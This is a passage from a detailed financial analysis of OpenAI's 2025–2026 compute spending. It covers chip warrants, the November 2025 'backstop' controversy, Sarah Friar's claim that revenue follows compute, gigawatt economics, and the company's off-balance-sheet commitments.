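OpenAI fell between these cases in 2025. It had tens of millions of paying subscribers and a million business customers, so its demand for chips was real rather than created by suppliers. But it was ordering far more chips than revenue from those customers could yet pay for. With the warrant it gave OpenAI, AMD was probably using its shares to win a big customer from Nvidia rather than to rescue a buyer short of cash. AMD gave Meta, the owner of Facebook, a nearly identical warrant in February 2026, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, and Meta makes large profits and did not need help to buy chips.

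The deals could still inflate expectations through the stock market. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* (October 2025), the interviewer pointed out that an OpenAI announcement could raise a partner's market value by 20% or more. Altman called the effect "a little silly" and did not expect it to last. Asked who would pay for the deals, he said, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it", but added that OpenAI would help its partners with financing until the revenue arrived. In August, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Expects to Spend 'Trillions' on Infrastructure* (2025), he had said the company was working on a new kind of financial instrument for compute.

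### The "backstop" of November 2025

On November 5, Friar said at a Wall Street Journal conference in California that OpenAI was looking for banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She described a government role as "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing to happen. She replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

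Under such a guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Lenders accept lower interest because taxpayers carry the risk. Friar's answer sounded like a request for public insurance on the largest spending program in the industry. The same day, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that the private sector and the government both had to play their part in building industrial capacity.

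Altman published a long post the next day. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quoted him as writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers". Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quoted one exception, which was that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, though it had not formally applied for any. Altman also suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity for their own purposes, and said that if OpenAI failed, other companies should carry on without it. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there would be no federal bailout of AI.

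But OpenAI had asked for other kinds of public help days earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that the company urged the White House in an October 27 letter to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to data centers, AI servers and electrical grid parts. If the whole cost of a $50 billion data center qualified, the credit would be worth $17.5 billion. According to Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid*, the company also used the letter to ask for grants, loans or loan guarantees for industries such as copper, where it argued that Chinese investment was distorting the market.

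The letter shows that OpenAI wanted taxpayers to cover part of the cost of data centers, including its own. It does not contradict Altman's denial, because a tax credit is not a guarantee. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed the issue of government support in two letters. In the first, published on November 18 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios what support they planned to give AI companies. She suspected that OpenAI might be tying itself so closely to the economy that the government would have to rescue it, but she offered no direct evidence that this was its strategy. She sent the second, *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* (Warren, 2026), to Altman on January 28, ten days after Friar's post on the $20 billion, when Sacks had still not replied to the first.

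### The leaked forecasts

The Wall Street Journal then obtained financial documents that OpenAI had shown investors that summer. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) summarized them for Fortune. OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, roughly three quarters of that year's revenue, and meaningful profits by 2030. Warren's letter cites other Journal articles as sources for the 2026 to 2028 revenue forecasts.

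| Year | Forecast revenue | Forecast result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | $9 billion loss |
| 2026 | $30 billion | about $17 billion cash burn |
| 2027 | $60 billion | about $34 billion cash burn |
| 2028 | $100 billion | about $74 billion operating loss |
| 2030 | about $200 billion | profit |

The amounts for 2026 and 2027 are based on OpenAI's expectation that it would burn cash equal to 57% of revenue in each year. They are not directly comparable with the operating loss for 2028, which can include costs that use no cash that year, such as paying staff in shares. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in total through 2029. That would leave about $55 billion for 2028 and 2029 together, less than the operating loss for 2028 alone. The gap may be due to different definitions or to forecasts made on different dates.

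Smith's figure of a $9 billion loss for all of 2025 is also smaller than Warren's figure of $13.5 billion for the first half alone. Smith's figure is expected spending of $22 billion minus sales of $13 billion, while a net loss can also include changes in the value of financial obligations. The audited accounts that leaked in June 2026 gave the actual result.

OpenAI drew up the documents before its latest computing deals, so Smith expected it to spend even more than they show. Almost $100 billion of the planned spending was for backup capacity, in case new products or research needed more compute than expected. Anthropic forecast that its cash burn would fall to about a third of revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, and that it would break even in 2028. In November 2025, Friar said that OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to, but she didn't publish the margins. The contrast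 with Anthropic makes her claim more plausible, because it suggests that large losses were partly a choice about how fast to expand.

### The case for a bubble

Warren's January letter is the fullest version of the critics' case, and it starts with the gap between OpenAI's commitments and its revenue. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years. That adds up to $1.1 trillion by the end of 2033, $300 billion less than the commitments.

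The calculation is rough. It leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, and it assumes no growth after 2030. Revenue growth of 20% a year from 2031 would add $274 billion by 2033 and close the gap. Warren also treated the whole $1.4 trillion as committed, although it probably included Nvidia's letter of intent and Broadcom's term sheet. But OpenAI must also pay its staff and other bills, so it would still lose money if its revenue only matched its computing commitments. The calculation also depends on OpenAI increasing its annualized revenue tenfold in five years.

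Warren, citing an article by Zitron, also warned that much of the spending would fall due as early as 2026. Oracle's accounts suggest a slower schedule for at least one big contract. Oracle expected to book only about 10% of its August backlog as revenue within twelve months and another 25% over the following two years. Those percentages cover all its customers, however, so OpenAI's payments could follow a different schedule.

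Debt was a more immediate worry, because OpenAI's partners owed much of it. Warren cited a Financial Times estimate that they had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025), Oracle would finance the new sites it was developing, and CoreWeave had borrowed specifically to fulfill its OpenAI contract. If OpenAI stopped paying, these companies would still owe their lenders. In December, Oracle (2025) reported a backlog of $523 billion and quarterly revenue of $16.1 billion. If the backlog includes the full $300 billion from OpenAI, 57% of it comes from a single company that is unprofitable.

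Skeptics also doubted that the chips would stay useful long enough to repay the debt. A company that spends $30 billion on chips must earn back $5 billion a year if they stay useful for six years, but $10 billion a year if newer chips make them uneconomic after three. Chips that lose value quickly are also poor security for a long loan.

Warren cited an October 2025 essay in which the investor Tomasz Tunguz asked whether Nvidia's investments echoed the telecoms bubble that burst in 2000. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telecoms companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. When investors stopped funding those companies, many went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and future sales. OpenAI's suppliers would face similar losses if it ran out of money. But the fiber-optic cable from that boom stayed useful for decades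 and later carried much of the growth in internet traffic, whereas chips left idle for a few years would be worth far less.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's executives answered that the company was short of computing power. "I don't think there's enough exuberance about AI", Friar said at the November 5 conference, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI 'Exuberance'* (2025). Altman's post the next day, which CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) quotes at length, argued that having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious risk than having too much. Data centers take years to build, so OpenAI could not wait for demand to appear before ordering them.

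There was evidence of a shortage of computing capacity. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Altman told reporters that API traffic had doubled within 48 hours and that compute was now limiting it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Quartz cited Altman's claim that ChatGPT use had risen tenfold in 18 months. Altman also wrote in a post that OpenAI and its competitors were already restricting products and delaying features for lack of capacity, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. In 2000, by contrast, much of the newly laid fiber carried no traffic.

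But a shortage in 2025 is weak evidence about demand in 2030. Although OpenAI was struggling to meet demand with 1.9 GW, an investor could not infer that customers would use another 26 GW. Most ChatGPT users also paid nothing, and people will use more of a free service than they would buy. The API evidence is better in this respect because developers pay for every token. Altman acknowledged the uncertainty to Stratechery and called the spending a "company scale bet".

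### Predictions that later events could test

Altman predicted on November 6 that annualized revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of the year, and Friar reported in January that it had. It was still too early to check the larger predictions.

| Question | OpenAI's expectation | Critics' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027, about $200 billion in 2030 | too little to cover the commitments |
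| New capacity | customers use it as soon as it is ready | some of it stands idle |
| Payment | OpenAI's revenue, with financing until it arrives | constant fundraising and strain on indebted partners |
| Government | no guarantees for data centers | pressure for a rescue |

The first gigawatts of Nvidia and AMD chips and the first Broadcom racks were all due in the second half of 2026. Money began changing hands sooner, including in another circular deal, in which Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI would use 2 GW of Amazon's chips.

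Both sets of predictions could come true. Customers could use every new data center fully as soon as it opened, as Altman expected, and still pay OpenAI less than it spent on the capacity. Full use would therefore ease the fear of idle chips without showing that OpenAI could pay for the data centers.

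## January 2026: the claim that revenue follows compute

In her January post, Friar gave investors a reason to expect that customers would pay for OpenAI's new data centers. Her argument that revenue follows compute runs in a circle:

1. Capacity limits how many customers OpenAI can serve and how much research it can do to improve its models.
2. Better models make better products, which attract more users.
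3. Users bring in revenue through subscriptions, usage fees and advertising.
4. Revenue pays for more capacity.

Compute used for inference can raise revenue immediately, while compute used for research can do so only later. Friar believes that extra capacity "would have led to faster customer adoption and monetization", which is the causal part of her argument. OpenAI never had that extra capacity, so her three years of figures cannot show what effect it would have had.

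### Revenue per gigawatt

Friar's figures work out to revenue of $10 billion per gigawatt in both 2023 and 2024, and about $10.5 billion in 2025. A gigawatt running nonstop uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so in 2025 OpenAI earned about $1.20 for every kilowatt-hour its equipment could draw, several times what American households pay per kilowatt-hour.

Friar's revenue and capacity figures both seem to describe the end of each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reprints an OpenAI chart that gives the gigawatts as year-end values. The calculation can also be done for whole years, using recognized revenue from the audited accounts that leaked in June 2026 and the average of each year's opening and closing capacity.

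| Year | Year-end run rate per year-end GW | Recognized revenue | Average capacity | Recognized revenue per average GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $10 billion | $3.7 billion | 0.4 GW | $9.3 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.25 GW | $10.5 billion |

The ratio stays near $10 billion, so it does not depend on Friar's use of run rates. But it is less steady, rising 13% between 2024 and 2025 instead of 5%. The averages assume that OpenAI added the same amount of capacity every month. If capacity grew by the same percentage every month, the ratio would be $10.2 billion in 2024 and $11.6 billion in 2025.

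The 2023 figure is the least reliable. Friar rounded to a tenth of a gigawatt, so 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and $2 billion of revenue would then work out to between $8 billion and $13 billion per gigawatt. The ratio is exactly $10 billion two years in a row partly because of rounding.

### Other explanations for the match

Three yearly data points on two rising curves are weak evidence that one caused the other. Revenue and capacity both roughly tripled each year, so almost any way of pairing them gives a steady ratio. Dividing each year's revenue by the previous year's capacity gives $30 billion per gigawatt in 2024 and $33 billion in 2025, which would be consistent with research paying off a year later. Dividing each year's capacity by the previous year's revenue gives 0.30 GW per billion dollars in 2024 and 0.32 GW in 2025, which would be consistent with OpenAI buying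 capacity after its sales rose. The data fit these explanations about as well as they fit Friar's.

Friar's own description of how OpenAI buys compute suggests that revenue at least partly drives capacity. In January she wrote that the company commits capital "against real demand signals". Her July post for OpenAI, *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), listed user growth, business commitments, API use and revenue among the evidence behind the company's investment decisions. If OpenAI buys compute to match expected demand, compute and revenue would rise together even if doubling compute would not double revenue.

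Customers also paid for only part of the new capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reported OpenAI cloud computing bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. Recognized revenue equaled 54% of the first bill and 80% of the second, before salaries and other costs. OpenAI needed outside money for the rest, so the fourth step of Friar's cycle was incomplete. Investors' confidence may have increased both compute and revenue, because their money paid for chips and supported the free service from which OpenAI draws its subscribers.

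Anthropic's growth in early 2026 doesn't fit the claim well. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI, in an April memo to its investors, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025 and 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, or $6.4 billion per gigawatt, and had passed $30 billion by early April. At the 2025 ratio, a $30 billion run rate would have required 4.7 GW, more than OpenAI expected Anthropic to have in December. The capacity estimate comes from a competitor, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Anthropic's gross reporting of cloud sales raises its revenue per gigawatt but can't explain why the run rate more than tripled in a quarter.

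Anthropic then sought more compute. According to Epoch AI, it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google in April. It also agreed to rent all of one data center and part of another from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for up to $15 billion a year. In this case, the jump in revenue came before much of the capacity.

### What the gigawatts leave out

Electrical power is a poor measure of computing when chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's gigawatts into the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would supply the same computing power.

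| End of year | H100 equivalents | Annualized revenue | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | $2 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | $6 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | more than $20 billion | $11,500 |

Computing power grew about 17-fold while revenue grew tenfold, so revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40%. The size of the fall is uncertain because Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 ranges from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents. At the low end, revenue per H100 equivalent would still have been about $16,000, less than the central estimate for 2023. The estimates count only hardware. Better software let OpenAI do more with each chip, so revenue per unit of useful work probably fell further, as the drop in API prices suggests.

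Much of the capacity also did not directly serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, including training, and that research took a larger share in 2024. If half of the 1.9 GW served users, OpenAI earned about $21 billion per gigawatt of inference. If inference used 40% of the compute in 2024, an assumed figure, OpenAI earned $25 billion per gigawatt of inference that year. Revenue per gigawatt of inference may therefore have fallen, while a shift of compute from research to customers kept revenue per gigawatt of total compute steady at about $10 billion.

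About 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing in the autumn of 2025, so OpenAI could also have deliberately freed some capacity for paying customers by tightening the limits on free use. It would have given up future subscribers and advertising, but it had the option, so 1.9 GW did not set a hard ceiling on revenue.

Finally, Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 GW total leaves out the machines Microsoft used to run its own products on OpenAI's models, which could raise the total by as much as 25%. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from those products. If Friar's $20 billion includes these payments, counting all of the machines would lower the 2025 ratio to as little as $8.4 billion per gigawatt.

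### Signs of a shortage

More compute brings in more revenue only while capacity limits sales. Suppose OpenAI can serve 100 companies and 120 want to buy. Adding capacity for ten more would bring in ten customers, but if only 90 companies wanted to buy, it would bring in none.

For much of the period, OpenAI seemed to be short of capacity. The first ChatGPT Plus subscribers paid $20 a month partly for access at busy times, and Altman said in 2025 that the company was restricting products and delaying features. The April 2026 memo told investors that "compute is now a product constraint", although it was meant to present OpenAI's larger capacity as an advantage over Anthropic.

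Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reported that OpenAI had also abandoned video generation. Friar cited the company's video generator, Sora, as a case where heavy computing needs had forced hard choices, according to Shortform's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026), a summary of her June appearance on the All-In podcast. Dropping a product to free up chips is better evidence of a shortage than telling investors about one. But Brockman also gave a strategic reason for the change, saying he believed OpenAI's core language models were the right technology to bet on.

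Other buyers faced the same shortage. Epoch AI wrote in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in the first months of 2026. In October, The Information reported that every server Anthropic started using sooner "could be wildly profitable" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*). These reports support Friar's causal claim for companies that already have customers waiting.

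OpenAI's prices in the summer of 2026 are more mixed evidence of a compute shortage. On July 30, the company cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. A seller that cannot meet demand would normally raise prices. Friar reported that better software had reduced serving costs by 20%, which could explain the cut to Terra but not the much larger one to Luna. OpenAI may have been responding to competitors, or it may have had spare capacity for its cheaper models. It also charged twice the standard price for faster answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that capacity for fast answers from that model was still scarce.

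### "Gigawatt economics"

On the All-In podcast in June 2026, the investor and co-host Chamath Palihapitiya attributed to Friar the rule of thumb that a gigawatt of compute brings in roughly $10 billion of revenue a year and takes about $50 billion of capital to build. Shortform calls this way of planning "gigawatt economics". The revenue figure matches the ratio in Friar's January post. The cost is close to Altman's estimate, which *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* gives as about $1.4 trillion for 30 GW, or $47 billion per gigawatt.

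The revenue would cover the cost of building the gigawatt in five years if there were no running costs, such as electricity, maintenance and staff. The margin in the table below is the share of revenue left after paying running costs but before subtracting the cost of building.

| Margin | Yearly profit | Time to recover $50 billion | Recovered in 3 years | Recovered in 5 years | Recovered in 6 years |
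|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4 billion | 12.5 years | $12 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion |
| 60% | $6 billion | 8.3 years | $18 billion | $30 billion | $36 billion |
| 80% | $8 billion | 6.3 years | $24 billion | $40 billion | $48 billion |

Even at an 80% margin, the owner does not recover the full cost within six years. This estimate is slightly too pessimistic, because the buildings and power equipment outlast the chips. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of data center contracts, gives the costs of a site that IREN built for Microsoft. The data center cost $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, and the chips and their servers cost $29 million per megawatt, about two thirds of the total.

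Applying that split to $50 billion gives $33 billion for chips and $17 billion for everything else. If the chips last five years and the rest lasts twenty, the yearly cost is about $7.5 billion. An 80% margin would cover that, but a 60% margin would not. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost rises to $11.9 billion, more than the gigawatt's entire revenue. These figures exclude interest on borrowed money.

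The result would change if Altman could bring the cost of a gigawatt down to about $20 billion over the equipment's five-year life, as he said he hoped to do. At that price and a 60% margin, the gigawatt would pay for itself in a little over three years.

OpenAI rents most of its compute, so its partners usually pay the $50 billion and OpenAI pays them rent every year. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the basic cost of compute at about $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026). OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 falls within that range, at about $13 billion per gigawatt of average capacity. Its recognized revenue was $10.5 billion per gigawatt, so it lost about $2.5 billion per gigawatt before paying for anything else.

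Research accounts for that loss. If inference used half the compute and cost the same per gigawatt, it brought in $21 billion for every $13 billion of rent, a margin of about 38%. The research half had the same rent and no immediate revenue. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* argues that the research behind GPT-5 probably also informs later models, so charging all of it against GPT-5's sales makes the business look worse than it is. But OpenAI has to keep spending on research to stay competitive, so treating it as an investment does not reduce what the company spends each year.

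Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used the same $50 billion cost per gigawatt in October 2026 but assumed much higher revenue, $40 billion a year. At a 60% margin, this would shorten the payback time from more than eight years to about two. Cape Fear Advisors found that Huang's figure matched prices for three-to-six-month compute rentals. Prices in contracts of five years or more ranged from $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion per gigawatt, much closer to Friar's figure. Huang also counted the power of the whole facility, while most of the contract prices, and probably OpenAI's 1.9 GW, count only the computing equipment. A gigawatt of computing equipment needs a larger facility, which would cost more than $50 billion and take longer to pay off.

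### The August 2026 post

Friar returned to the subject on August 25 in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), with more emphasis on efficiency. She wrote that the value of OpenAI's computing system lay in "more useful intelligence from every unit of compute". OpenAI had just published the first test results for Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip. On a public benchmark using one of OpenAI's open models, Jalapeño had higher peak output per kilowatt and shorter delays than the commercial systems it was compared with. Friar also wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had set a new high on an index of coding agents while producing 54% fewer tokens than another leading model.

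More output per kilowatt could raise revenue per gigawatt if prices do not fall as fast as output rises. Friar expected lower prices to increase total sales and cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when it becomes more efficient to use. Revenue grows only if use rises faster than prices fall. After July's 80% price cut, customers would have to buy five times as many Luna tokens to keep that model's revenue the same.

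OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 gives little support to the idea that efficiency raises revenue per gigawatt. By Epoch AI's estimates, each gigawatt of OpenAI's compute delivered roughly 80% more computing power at the end of 2025 than two years earlier, but revenue per gigawatt rose only 5%. The gains went mostly into lower prices, free use and research. The lower prices may still have helped total revenue by attracting customers who would not have paid the old ones.

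The August post contains no revenue or gigawatt figures. In July, Friar wrote that the key questions included how quickly new capacity becomes productive and how efficiently OpenAI uses it. Figures for both would test her January claim much better than yearly totals, but she gave none.

### OpenAI's capacity in 2026

The best available numbers for OpenAI's 2026 capacity are forecasts. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. It also reported Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If a gigawatt still costs $13 billion a year, that would pay for an average of 3.8 GW. To reach that average by growing steadily from 1.9 GW, OpenAI would have to end the year at 5.8 GW, which is within the range of the outside forecasts.

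OpenAI's own figures are for later years. The April memo said the company had identified more than 8 GW of capacity, but identified capacity is not necessarily in operation. OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year and 30 GW by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

Revenue figures for 2026 are also incomplete. According to *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI reported a run rate of more than $40 billion as of July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a July OpenAI presentation forecast revenue of about $36 billion for the full year. The table combines these figures with the forecast of 5 to 6 GW, assuming that OpenAI adds capacity evenly through the year. Its last row uses the corrected run rate from the autumn.

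| Measure | Revenue | Capacity | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| July run rate | more than $40 billion | 3.5 to 4 GW | $10 billion to $11.6 billion |
| Full-year revenue (forecast) | $36 billion | 3.5 to 4 GW on average | $9.1 billion to $10.4 billion |
| Autumn run rate and year-end capacity | about $50 billion | 5 to 6 GW | $8.3 billion to $10 billion |

As far as these estimates show, the ratio held through the middle of 2026, but it was probably somewhat lower by the end of the year. Revenue was flat in the autumn, so any capacity OpenAI added then did not immediately increase sales. Some of that capacity may have gone to research that will increase revenue later. Patel said in August that AI developers were moving compute from inference to research, which would lower revenue per gigawatt for a time even if demand was strong.

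Friar had allowed for such periods in January, when she wrote, "At times, capacity leads usage. At other times, usage leads capacity." This reasonably describes a business that orders data centers years in advance, but it makes her claim hard to disprove, because either a rise or a fall in the ratio is consistent with it. It also limits the causal claim, since more compute would not bring in customers faster when capacity already exceeds usage.

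OpenAI's long-term plans assume a similar ratio. The July presentation forecasts $350 billion of revenue in 2030, or $11.7 billion for each of the 30 GW planned for that year. The ratio can be tested sooner, at the end of 2027. Epoch AI used 12 GW as an example of what "low double-digit" might mean by then. At $10.5 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would need annualized revenue of $126 billion, about two and a half times its level in the autumn of 2026.

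## 2026: the claim of a light balance sheet

OpenAI plans to use all this capacity without owning most of it. In January, Friar wrote that the company copes with uneven growth by "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning", and by signing flexible contracts. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes. A company that builds its own data centers has a heavy one, with buildings, chips and often large loans. OpenAI instead pays other companies to build the data centers, buy the chips and let it use them.

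OpenAI meant the contracts to let it switch providers or hardware if a data center opened late or one make of chip became too expensive. Three years earlier, it had relied on a single provider. By the end of March, OpenAI (2026) listed five cloud companies (Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google) and five kinds of chip, including its own design. In practice, it had less choice of hardware than this suggests, because it still trained its models on Nvidia chips and used them for most inference.

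Friar also wrote that OpenAI commits capital in stages, as demand appears. It might, for example, order one gigawatt and decide on another once customers are using the first. She said this let the company expand "without locking in more of the future than the market has earned". The technology site Tom's Hardware remarked skeptically that her post made OpenAI sound very cautious, when many analysts considered it an unusually heavy spender.

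Someone still has to pay for the buildings and chips, and OpenAI relies on its partners' balance sheets for much of that spending. Business Chief's *Open AI CFO* quotes Friar writing on LinkedIn that compute takes "foresight, commitment and the balance sheet to support it".

### One data center in three sets of accounts

Suppose a data center and its chips cost $5 billion and stay useful for five years. The builder borrows the full amount at 8% interest and repays the loan at $1.25 billion a year.

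If OpenAI owns the data center, its balance sheet shows a $5 billion asset and a $5 billion debt on opening day.

If OpenAI leases the data center for five years at $1.25 billion a year, it commits to paying $6.25 billion in rent. Under American accounting rules, a tenant generally records the present value of its future rent as a liability, along with an asset for the right to use the property. At 8% interest, the present value is about $5 billion, so the lease looks much like ownership on the balance sheet. But the tenant records the liability and asset only when the lease begins, so a lease signed in 2026 on a data center that opens in 2028 stays off the balance sheet for two years.

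If OpenAI buys computing as a service, the provider owns and runs the data center and might charge $1.5 billion a year, including electricity and staff. OpenAI records the charge as an expense as it uses the service. Its promise to pay $7.5 billion over five years does not appear on the balance sheet, although large fixed commitments are usually disclosed in the notes to the accounts. A contract generally counts as a lease if the customer controls specific equipment, and as a service if the provider keeps control and can, for example, move the customer's work to other machines.

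The table shows what happens if OpenAI's demand for the data center disappears after two years.

| Arrangement | OpenAI's balance sheet at opening | What OpenAI still owes after two years | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | $5 billion asset, $5 billion debt | $3.2 billion to lenders | OpenAI |
| Lease | about $5 billion asset and liability | $3.75 billion in rent | OpenAI, until the lease ends |
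| Service with fixed payments | nothing | $4.5 billion in fees | OpenAI |
| Service that OpenAI can cancel | nothing | nothing, or a cancellation fee | the provider, which owes its lenders $3.2 billion |

Both service contracts keep the data center off OpenAI's balance sheet, but OpenAI bears the loss under one and the provider bears it under the other. Who bears the risk depends on the minimum payments and cancellation rights. The party left with an idle data center can reduce its loss if it finds someone else to rent it. Fixed payments protect the provider only while OpenAI can pay. If OpenAI ran out of money, its partners and their lenders would lose money under every arrangement except ownership, where OpenAI's own lenders would bear the loss.

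### What OpenAI had promised by March 2026

The Information's *OpenAI’s Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO* tested Friar's description against the company's financial statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* relayed the main figures. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million in lease liabilities. It spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in the first quarter. It also had about $665 billion in commitments that did not appear on its balance sheet.

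The balance sheet was therefore as light as Friar had said. Although OpenAI had no debt, it had owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to the audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its commitments were also about 19 times the revenue it expected for 2026.

OpenAI's commitments covered long-term access to chips, power and data centers from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and projects including Stargate, according to *OpenAI: Reportedly $0 debt, $665B in commitments* (Smalera, 2026), a newsletter from the brokerage Augment. Smalera saw no suggestion that OpenAI had accounted for the commitments improperly, but noted that the figures appeared to be unaudited.

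In February, Muppidi and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, had reported the same number, $665 billion, as the amount OpenAI planned to spend on training and running its models through 2030. If both reports are right, OpenAI had already signed contracts for about as much computing as it planned to buy by 2030. Because contracts are much harder to change than plans, that would leave little room to respond to "real demand signals". Some of the contracts may run beyond 2030, or one of the reports may be wrong about whether the spending was planned or committed.

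No one has published the minimum payments or cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders can only partly judge how flexible the contracts are. The AMD deal fits Friar's description best, because OpenAI had to buy only the first of six gigawatts. Nvidia's letter of intent and Broadcom's term sheet also left room for changes when the companies signed them in 2025. The $250 billion Microsoft contract appears much firmer, and so does Oracle's, judging by its backlog.

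IFR, a capital markets publication, reported signs that the strategy was "coming back to bite OpenAI". It cited bank projections that more than $80 billion of deferred commitments would come due in 2026, some of them under the Microsoft contract. OpenAI probably did not pay that much. Its expected revenue of $35 billion and cash burn of $45 billion imply total spending of about $80 billion for the year, including salaries. Either the banks' projection was too high or partners let OpenAI postpone some payments again. Postponement would support Friar's claim of flexibility, but OpenAI would still have to pay later.

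### Who borrowed

Partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build for OpenAI by late 2025, according to the Financial Times estimate that Warren cited. Some cloud companies in the industry add another step by setting up a separate company that owns the chips and takes out the loan. Smalera wrote that CoreWeave had reportedly borrowed $18.8 billion this way, with the chips as security. CoreWeave has other customers, so OpenAI's contracts support only part of that debt.

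A data center that Meta is building in Louisiana shows how such an arrangement can divide the risk. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of a joint company and Meta owns 20%. The joint company reportedly raised about $27 billion through bonds, and Meta leases the site from it for an initial four years. Meta could leave after that, but it has guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. The short lease makes Meta's obligation look small, but Meta still bears much of the long-term risk because of the guarantee. Investors would need to know whether OpenAI has given similar guarantees.

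Nvidia might instead provide the guarantee for one proposed site, a 10 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SoftBank's energy business would build and OpenAI would lease. Smalera reported in August that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of as much as $250 billion for the companies financing the project, covering construction and the lease but not the chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Lenders would have little need for the guarantee if they fully trusted OpenAI to pay the rent. OpenAI would also have to record a very large lease liability on its balance sheet once the lease began.

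OpenAI showed little sign of buying its own data centers in 2026. It moved closest to ownership by developing a chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. But OpenAI could design a chip without owning many of them. If a partner bought the finished chips and rented them to OpenAI, they would stay off its balance sheet too. OpenAI was also spending money on a consumer device, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a summary of The Information's reporting published on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

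### The changing compute budget

In February, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, far less than the $1.4 trillion that Altman had announced in November. It also projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026).

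The reduction was smaller than it looked because Altman's total covered eight years, while the February figure covered about five. By July, according to Stan, a presentation obtained by the Financial Times put spending through 2030 at $856 billion.

| Date of plan | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $120 billion |
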